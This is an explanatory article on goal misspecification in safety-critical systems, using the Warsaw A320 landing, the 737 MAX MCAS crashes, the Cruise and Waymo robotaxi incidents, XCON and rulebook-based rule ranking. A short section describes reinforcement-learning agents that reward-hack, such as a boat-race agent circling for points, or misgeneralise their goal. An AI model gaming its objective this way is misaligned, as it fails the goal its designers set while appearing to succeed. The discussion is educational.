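# Goal misspecification, reward hacking and formal rules in safety-critical systems

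## Goals, rules, specifications and proofs

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft, a radiotherapy machine or a self-driving car, is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Explicit rules govern much of the software in these systems, often in the form "if this holds, do that". Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) point out in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* that engineers favour rules because they can monitor a running system for violations and can sometimes prove beforehand that the software obeys them.

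Obeying rules is only useful if the rules capture what people wanted. People usually describe a goal in ordinary language as an outcome in the world (passengers should arrive unhurt), while a rule for a machine has to refer to things the machine can sense and do. *Goal misspecification* is a mismatch between the goal and the specification or objective that should express it. Engineers knew about this problem long before machine learning. Machine learning adds a training process that pushes a system towards whatever satisfies the written objective, including behaviour that the objective's authors would have immediately rejected.

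### From goal to behaviour

Three steps lead from a goal to a machine's behaviour. First, somebody turns the goal into a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do at the points where it senses and acts. Second, a programmer or a training process turns the specification into a program. Third, the program runs on physical hardware in a real environment.

Each step can fail on its own. The specification may leave out part of the goal, or achieve it only under conditions that turn out not to hold. The program may violate the specification because of a bug. Even a correct program may run on a computer that breaks down or receive readings from a faulty sensor.

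Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates the first step, which is the least familiar, with a car's automatic handbrake. The goal is for the brake to release when the driver wants to drive off. No sensor detects what a driver wants, but the controller can read the engine speed and switch off the brake, so the specification is to switch off the brake when the engine speed is up. This achieves the goal only if the engine speeds up when, and only when, the driver wants to leave. As van Lamsweerde notes, the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A driver who parks on a slope, stays in her seat and turns on the cooling may therefore roll downhill even though the software meets its specification.

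A *domain assumption* is a claim about the world that the specification relies on to achieve the goal. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses, which usually hold (his example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and expectations about how people will behave. Problems tend to come from the hypotheses and expectations.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in requirements engineering, made the role of these assumptions exact in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In Zave's own summary of its message, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the central condition in one line:

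E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which is the goal stated as a condition on the world. E is the domain assumptions, and S is the specification. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R by logic alone. R may mention anything, including passengers and their wishes, but S may mention only what the machine and its surroundings share, such as a button press or a motor switch. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the condition to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering*.

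*Formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a system or a model of it satisfies a formal specification, establishes a different claim:

P ⊨ S

This reads "program P satisfies specification S" and contains neither E nor R. A verifier can settle it because P and S are both formal objects. E, however, is a claim about roads, weather and drivers, and Jackson warns that any general statement about such things may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A machine could also check the deduction from E and S to R once somebody had written all three in logic, but a team would still need to find out by observation whether E was true and ask people whether R was what they wanted.

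### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. It ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond. One pilot and one passenger died.

The aircraft had three ways of stopping: ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift and press the wheels onto the runway), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the designers kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. The logic had to work that out from the landing gear. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

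- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, work once wheel speed on both gears exceeds 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates. (The report's narrative instead ties the brakes to a wheel speed of 72 knots, and the two passages do not agree.)

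The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and came in fast. They also banked right against the crosswind, so the right main gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the brakes did not work when the pilot tried them, the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. Recorder data in the transcript published by the University of Bielefeld (1996) show the reversers reaching full power with about 900 metres of runway left.

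The case fits Jackson's formula closely. The requirement R was that once the aircraft has landed, the spoilers extend if the crew selects them. The specification S was the pair of tests on load and wheel speed. The assumption E was that whenever the aircraft has landed, it passes at least one of the two tests. R follows from E and S. At Warsaw, E was false for nine seconds, and the software did exactly what S required. The accident would therefore not invalidate a proof that the program satisfied S.

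The wheel-speed test was there for landings with too little weight on the gear, but it failed. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, attributes the failure to aquaplaning, in which the tyres slid on a film of water and never spun up to speed. This is his reconstruction, and the official report suggests aquaplaning only later in the landing roll. He also estimates that at 152 knots, roughly the speed at first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes and the wheels only 7.3. The word "landed" is therefore less clear than it looks, since an aircraft with one wheel on the runway and seven-eighths of its weight on its wings is in some respects still flying.

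The investigators put the crew's decisions, not the braking logic, first among the causes, and listed the design of the aircraft as something that affected the crew's actions. They had reason to blame the crew, since the tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. Leyman's model suggests that both the braking logic and the crew's decisions mattered. If one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to trigger braking, as on the later A330 and A340, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres with nothing else changed. Under the existing logic, it would have stopped after 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual, because a slower wing puts more weight on the wheels.

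Leyman calculated that the logic works up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots in conditions where the wind itself might reach 30 knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15. In van Lamsweerde's terms, the specification relied on an expectation about pilots, and Lufthansa's procedures let them fly close to the logic's limit. The University of Bielefeld hosts Leyman's analysis and describes him as formerly responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace. It also hosts a causal graph of the accident by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin, which shows causal factors that the investigators mentioned in the body of their report but left out of its list of causes.

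### When training finds the gap

At Warsaw, an unlucky combination of wind, water and speed exposed a weak spot in the braking logic that nobody was looking for. Training a system by optimisation is different because it searches for whatever scores well.

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, designers choose a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. An algorithm then adjusts the system's *policy* (its mapping from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions) until the score is high. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the goal.

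The standard example dates from 2016, when OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal was to finish the race quickly, and OpenAI used the game's score as a proxy. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent settled in a lagoon and drove in circles, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

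A formal specification can be as incomplete as a game score. When a system exploits a gap in the specification, the more exact name for this is *specification hacking*.

A trained system can also go wrong when the objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns points only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, a second player who knows the order leads the way, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers swapped in a leader who always visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. The reward was correct throughout, but following a reliable leader earns the same score as pursuing the right order, and training had produced a policy of following.

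Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Under their definition, the system must keep the abilities it would need for the intended goal but behave in a way that fits some other goal. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as an ordinary failure of ability.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In another of their experiments, an agent collects apples, which earn points, and shields, which earn nothing but protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. More varied training fixed the problem without any change to the reward. More varied races would not have fixed the boat's behaviour, which needed a better scoring rule. A proof that the sphere-visiting policy earned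 the correct reward in every situation, if anyone could produce one, would rule out misgeneralisation. A proof that the boat's policy achieved a high score would only confirm that it satisfied a flawed scoring rule, which it did by going in circles.

### One rule in two logics

*First-order logic* is the logic of objects, their properties and their relations, with the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). A rule about red lights might look like this:

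∀v ∀l ((Approaches(v, l) ∧ Red(l)) → StopsBefore(v, l))

For every vehicle v and every light l, if v approaches l and l is red, then v stops before l. The formula specifies exactly which vehicles and lights it covers, but it expresses "before" and "after" only through the meaning given to the predicate StopsBefore. *TR2MTL* (2024), a paper on translating traffic rules into logic, observes that non-temporal encodings in general work around time by leaving it implicit in their predicates.

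*Temporal logic* brings time into the open. In linear temporal logic, the version that *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) applies to overtaking, a formula describes a whole sequence of moments, with operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives as an example the rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. A first attempt could be:

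□(red → ◇stopped)

At every moment, if the light is red, the car stops at that moment or later. A car that runs the light and parks at home ten minutes afterwards satisfies this perfectly. The words "before the intersection" have gone missing. A second attempt puts them back:

□((red ∧ behindLine) → (behindLine U green))

A closer formula is "whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car stays behind the line until the light is green." But "until" in this logic also requires that the light eventually turns green, so a car waiting at a light stuck on red violates the formula whatever it does. A weaker form of "until" removes this requirement.

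A rule can also be *vacuous*, meaning that the system satisfies it but the rule does not constrain the behaviour it was meant to constrain. If a programmer connects the symbol "red" to the wrong camera output, so that it is never true, every possible drive satisfies the rule and a verifier reports success. Linear temporal logic cannot express how long something may take, so *TR2MTL* uses metric temporal logic, a variant that attaches time limits to the operators.

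*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* separates codification, which turns the legal sentence into a formula, from concretisation, which defines each predicate in terms of measurements. The red-light formulas above went wrong in codification. The A320's problem was in concretisation, where "on the ground" was defined as a load of 6,300 kg on each leg or a wheel speed of 72 knots.

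Real systems need many rules at once. A *rule theory* is a set of logical formulas stating domain facts, constraints and rules, together with everything that follows from them. If we add to the first-order rule above that ambulances on call do not stop at red lights, and that an ambulance on call is approaching a red light, the theory entails both that the ambulance stops and that it does not. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the theory no longer distinguishes permitted actions from forbidden ones. To fix this, someone has to write the exception into the first rule. Rehan and colleagues describe how small changes to a large rule base lead to revisions of many other rules, and this is one way that happens. Such rule sets have a reputation for being *brittle*, meaning that they work in the cases their designers foresaw and fail abruptly in others.

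Nearly all researchers who work on these problems accept that a specification can miss its goal, but they disagree about how much of the mismatch formal rules can remove. One group thinks the rules can remove much of it if people rank them so that the less important ones give way in a conflict. Another wants to express the domain assumptions as a mathematical model of the world and prove safety against that model. Others disagree with both groups, arguing that any written goal is only evidence of what people want and that a system should treat it as provisional and open to correction. The newest proposal is to have language models do much of the drafting by turning principles in ordinary language into rule theories, which automated checkers and human experts then examine.

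## How rule-based safety systems have failed

All four views have to explain the same accidents and near misses. Three recent cases, each a different kind of failure, have good official documentation. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function followed a simple rule using data from one faulty sensor. In San Francisco, a robotaxi that had just run over a pedestrian carried out a routine manoeuvre when it should have stayed still. In Austin and Atlanta, driverless cars slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past them while children were getting on or off.

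### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

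The US National Transportation Safety Board sets out the original logic in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

- MCAS became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed relative to sound.
- It then moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and moved it back once the measured angle fell below the threshold.
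- Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger the system. In Jackson's terms, the specification S defined the response to a measured angle, and the requirement R concerned the real angle. The domain assumption E was that the two angles matched, and one faulty sensor made it false.

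On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died.

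A false reading alone would not necessarily have been fatal. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified two further problems in its preliminary review of the aircraft. MCAS reset whenever a pilot used the trim switch and let go, so a pilot who naturally countered an unwanted nose-down movement this way allowed MCAS to command another. Each command also moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so several in a row could move it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors, allows one activation for each episode of high angle of attack, and stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to counter it.

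All three changes alter the rule itself, so, as at Warsaw, a proof that the program followed its rule would not have prevented the accidents. But the FAA's list of seven safety issues also includes an ordinary implementation error. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator. Verification could have caught this error if the specification had included the warning.

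The design also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unintended activation of MCAS. On that basis, Boeing rated such an activation a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing checked the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure behind the movement. On the accident flights, the same bad sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several symptoms to interpret instead of one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had never considered repeated activations in the simulator, and had assumed that crews would respond correctly within three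 seconds to a system they did not know existed.

Boeing's assumption had some basis, because one crew did roughly what the company expected. The night before the Lion Air crash, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same fault. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, describes how an off-duty pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor. He later switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and flew the rest of the way to Jakarta trimming by hand. The control column shook for about 96 minutes. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. Flight data suggest that the motor was switched back on by about half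 a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

Pilots responded as expected on only one of the three flights, and that flight had an extra person in the cockpit. That is much too weak a basis for a "major" rating. Boeing had a chance to reconsider the rating in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds and repeated the simulator assessment, but left it unchanged.

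### Pulling over after a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

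Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by a law firm and a partly redacted one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Despite its name, this condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over after a minor bump makes sense because a car standing in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. Cruise also had another reason to want its cars out of the way, because critics had attacked it for robotaxis that stalled and blocked streets. Koopman suggests, without claiming to know, that this pressure shaped the design.

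Pulling over is the wrong response when somebody is under the car, so a safe response depended on classifying the collision correctly. The software classified it as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. The car's body partly blocked its laser sensors' view at close range. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because the software detected a slipping wheel and classified it as a mechanical anomaly. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

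Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Every part apparently worked as designed, and the car's behaviour was still unacceptable. The pullover rule did not require the car to know where the pedestrian was before it moved. Koopman proposes that a car should stay still until the location of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. Cruise's car instead moved unless its software recognised a reason to stay. Koopman's rule would leave more cars blocking lanes while they wait for help, although in this case the wait would have been short. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and saw that the car was already pulling over.

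It is harder to say whether a written rule or a learned component failed. Exponent identified one learned component, the model that predicted where pedestrians would go. Before the other driver hit her, the woman had walked across the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in that lane, because the model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this a potential breach of California's vehicle code, under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. A defense lawyer could dispute the breach because of the "or", and anyone translating the law into formal logic would have to decide what that word permits.

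Less is documented about the collision detector, which mistook the impact for a side collision. Cruise told regulators that its "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make a car pull over when it should stay still, such as after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, quotes this statement and Cruise's assurance that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Neither NHTSA nor Koopman reports whether the detector was hand-written or trained, or whether the update changed a rule, a threshold or a model. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and later went out of business, and NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

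### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

The third case concerns the rule that traffic must stop, and remain stopped, when a school bus shows its flashing red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had clearly built the requirement to stop into its cars. In the incident that prompted a federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then steered around the front of it and drove down its whole left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off.

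Waymo explained the cause in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was also designed to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Both goals are reasonable and don't conflict in most traffic, but they do when a school bus is stopped, because the bus has priority and other vehicles are supposed to stay where they are.

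This second aim had been in the software for some time without causing trouble. The behaviour appeared only after a release dated 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo had not changed the component that went wrong, but with the new predictions the software began to classify waiting cars as obstructing buses. The first event Waymo later traced to this cause took place on 22 September. The company identified the problem in October, updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

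Waymo wrote that in its updated software, moving out of a vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus. This description could fit either swapping the order of two written rules or retraining a trained planner with an added penalty for passing buses. It is unclear from the filing which parts of the system Waymo wrote by hand and which it trained, including the new prediction method.

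The update did not end the violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin school district had counted 23 by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since the previous May. Austin's bus cameras had recorded 19 before the recall, more than the 12 citations that Waymo tied to the conflict between its two aims. Citations and camera recordings measure different things, but the gap means that some violations may have had other causes.

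At least one other cause is on record. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading students, and its software sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Ranking the two aims correctly would have made no difference, because the school bus rule applies only to a school bus with its signals on, and the assistant had just reported that this wasn't one.

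The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes footage from 19 December in which a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Waymo told the newspaper that it had been collecting data on buses' light patterns with the school district. This suggests that the company suspected its cars had trouble recognising the signals, though it did not say so.

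Later in 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that lasts, the later changes have probably helped, but Waymo has not publicly described them in as much detail as it described the update in its recall filing. NHTSA is still asking what caused the incidents after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

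### Why large rule sets become brittle

Waymo's August release is a small example of something the builders of *expert systems* knew well by the 1980s. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules. One of the best documented is R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers ordered computers as lists of parts. XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts, including cabinets and cables, should fit together. It was not safety-critical, but DEC used it every day for years, and its developers published figures on what it took to maintain.

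DEC put XCON to work in 1980 with fewer than 800 rules. Judith Bachant and McDermott reported in *R1 Revisited* (1984) that it had grown to more than 3,000. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Elliot Soloway, Bachant and Keith Jensen in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is roughly 60 changed rules a week. DEC was still satisfied with the program's results but found it increasingly difficult to modify, so it was rewriting it in a new language, RIME.

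Much of this turnover came from DEC's steady release of new products, whose parts had their own constraints, rather than from bad rules. The figures therefore measure how much work it takes to keep a rule set up to date, not how often the rules were wrong. They come from a single system, but they help explain why the work gets harder as the rule set grows.

Adding an if-then rule can change what existing rules do, even though the rules are in principle independent, because several rules often match the same situation and the program has to choose between them. XCON's original language did this partly by preferring the rule with the more specific conditions. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the next free slot, and an engineer adds another that puts a particular model of drive in the second cabinet. The new rule then applies to that model without anyone editing the old one. This is convenient,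 but the effect of the old rule now depends on a rule that its author never saw. If someone later adds a condition to the old rule, it may become the more specific of the two and apply to that model again without warning.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs. Most pairs never apply to the same order, but someone has to identify the ones that do. Exceptions are harder to check because many can occur together. Twenty exceptions that can each be present or absent produce over a million combinations, so testing each exception separately covers almost none of them. If the ambulance at the red light is also beside a stopped school bus, for example, someone has to decide how the two exceptions combine, because neither one specifies this.

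The rules also have to be drawn out of experts, a step called knowledge acquisition. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build some of the first expert systems, identified it as the field's bottleneck in the 1970s. Specialists can usually tell whether a particular answer is right, but they struggle to state in advance every condition that makes it right. Often they notice a missing condition only when the program gets a case wrong. DEC could tolerate this because a bad XCON configuration wasted only some time and a few cables, and someone corrected the rule after a technician noticed the error. The designers of MCAS and of Cruise's pullover manoeuvre had to find the missing conditions in advance, because the first error could kill someone.

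### Counting the causes

Individual accidents can show that specifications fail, but not how often they fail compared with code, hardware or operators. A few studies have tried to count the failures from each source.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo space probes. She traced the causes of both the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft and those that could not. The dangerous errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Simple coding mistakes inside a single module were rare.

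The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked at industrial control systems in *Out of Control*, first published in 1995. It took 34 incidents and assigned each one to the phase of the system's life in which the main cause arose:

| Phase | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
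| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The second row fits what happened at DEC and Waymo, where people changed a working system and had to deal with the consequences elsewhere. People usually quote the first row, but it deserves some caution. Its 44 per cent represents 15 of 34 incidents, so judging a few of them differently would noticeably change the result. HSE's category is also wider than goal misspecification, since it includes failures to specify how reliable a safety function had to be. It would include a plant whose specification named the right shutdown but allowed an insufficiently reliable device to perform it, even though nobody had misunderstood the goal.

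Later studies of spacecraft and aerospace failures reached similar conclusions. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical, Software Anomalies During Operations* (2004), Lutz and Carmen Mikulski studied nearly 200 serious anomalies during the operation of seven spacecraft and found that they often revealed requirements nobody had known about. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023), Lorraine Prokop of NASA reviewed 55 well-known aerospace software failures and attributed about 40 per cent of them to missing code, a category that covers missing requirements and unanticipated situations. None of these studies covers many machine-learned systems, so they provide little evidence of how often a trained driving policy fails for the same reasons.

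All of these samples are also biased, because they contain only errors that survived earlier checks, and those checks are much better at catching coding errors than specification errors. A tester usually gets the expected result from the specification, so a program that follows a wrong specification passes the test. Lutz's errors came from integration and system testing, after programmers had already tested the individual modules, and the errors behind HSE's and Prokop's incidents had survived every check.

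Suppose a team makes 900 coding errors and 100 specification errors, and testing removes 99 per cent of the coding errors but only half of the specification errors. Nine coding errors and 50 specification errors remain. Specification errors have gone from 10 per cent of the team's errors to about 85 per cent of those that can still cause an accident.

The counts are therefore good evidence about the sources of danger in thoroughly tested systems. They are poor evidence that engineers are worse at writing specifications than at writing code, and they are no reason to check code less. Coding errors are rare in these samples largely because people look for them, and a team that stopped looking would soon have accidents caused by coding errors.

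Any such count also depends on how investigators assign blame. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings on Lion Air flight 610 was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and neither the shop nor the airline's engineers caught the error. The rule relied on one sensor, the hazard rating depended on the pilots responding correctly, and the captain of the previous flight did not report that he had needed the cut-out switches. HSE's method would require investigators to assign the crash to a single phase. Specification is probably the best choice, because a rule that compared both sensors would have made the bad repair harmless. But an investigator more interested in maintenance could classify the same crash under maintenance, which would change the percentages.

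## The case for explicit rules in order of priority

Waymo's cars drove past school buses because they prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying still for it, and the company's update reversed that priority. Supporters of ranked rules think somebody should set such priorities before a car goes on the road. They would state every rule formally, decide which one takes precedence when two conflict, and open the most important of these decisions to public debate.

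The main alternative to explicit rules is to judge a car by its driving record, which takes a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. At 30 miles per hour, a self-driving car would need to cover more than 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver. They expect society to demand a car a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles, and they argue that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Discarding all earlier mileage after every edit seems excessive, but Waymo's August release illustrates the reason for their concern.

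Explicit rules also help after an accident. If engineers have written down the rules and their order, investigators can work out which rule produced the car's behaviour.

### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

Much of the later work on ranked rules starts from the *rulebook*, a formalism developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019). A rulebook compares outcomes, each of which is a complete course of events that includes the movements of everyone else on the road. A rule r gives each outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if x fully complies and grows with the severity of the violation. A rulebook treats no outcome as impossible or forbidden, because a car with only bad options still has to take one.

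The rules stand in a *pre-order*, a ranking that need not compare every pair. Two rules are comparable if one ranks above the other, equivalent if they rank equally, and incomparable if nobody has said how they relate. The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

So x may do worse than y on some rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single chain, this works like alphabetical order: x and y are compared on the top rule first, and on the next one only if they tie.

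Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary vehicle in the road and four possible paths. Path a ends at the vehicle. Path b passes it within the lane but comes too close. Paths c and d cross the lane boundary and leave enough room, and d is longer than c. Suppose the rule against getting blocked ranks highest, the rule on path length ranks lowest, and the rules on clearance and lane keeping lie in between but are not ranked against each other. Then b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but b is neither better nor worse than c or d. Censi and colleagues consider this gap useful because it lets a regulator leave details to manufacturers, but a manufacturer must eventually fill it, since the car has to choose a path. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a. The company's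 planner, set up for its Renault Zoe research car, stayed in the lane under the first ranking and crossed the boundary under the second.

Engineers can extend a rulebook by ranking two rules that were incomparable, merging equally ranked rules into one (for example, as a weighted sum), or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses an existing strict preference between outcomes. A national authority could therefore write a base rulebook, and a city or manufacturer could add to it without reversing its strict preferences.

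XCON's engineers had no such guarantee, but the guarantee covers only new rules added at the bottom of the ranking. The conditions missing from MCAS and from Cruise's pullover manoeuvre concerned people's lives, so they belonged near the top, where a new rule can overturn any decision made by the rules below it. Engineers who discover such a rule late would still have to recheck everything it outranks.

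Ranking groups of rules takes less work than ranking each rule. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs. Censi and colleagues would sort them into about a dozen groups, which form only 66 pairs and need to be ranked only once. They consider every priority open to discussion except putting human safety first, and they want governments to settle the priorities that affect safety and liability.

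### Weighted sums and strict priority

An alternative to ranking the rules is to give every violation a penalty and choose the outcome with the lowest total. For example, a car that comes up behind an obstacle can hit it, cross the lane line to get past, or stop. In this example, the penalties are invented: 50 points for each metre per second of impact speed, 10 for each metre over the line and 1 for each second of delay.

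| Option | Impact speed (m/s) | Distance over line (m) | Delay (s) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the obstacle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The weighted sum ranks crossing the line highest. A strict priority order, with avoiding a collision first, not crossing the lane line second and avoiding delay third, ranks stopping highest because it is the only option that violates neither of the first two rules.

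Now suppose that heavy oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing and raises the expected delay to 150 seconds. The penalty is 150 points for stopping and still 100 for hitting the obstacle, so a car using the weighted sum drives into the obstacle. Multiplying the collision penalty by ten would prevent this only until the expected delay passed 1,000 seconds. Under the strict order, no amount of saved time makes the collision acceptable.

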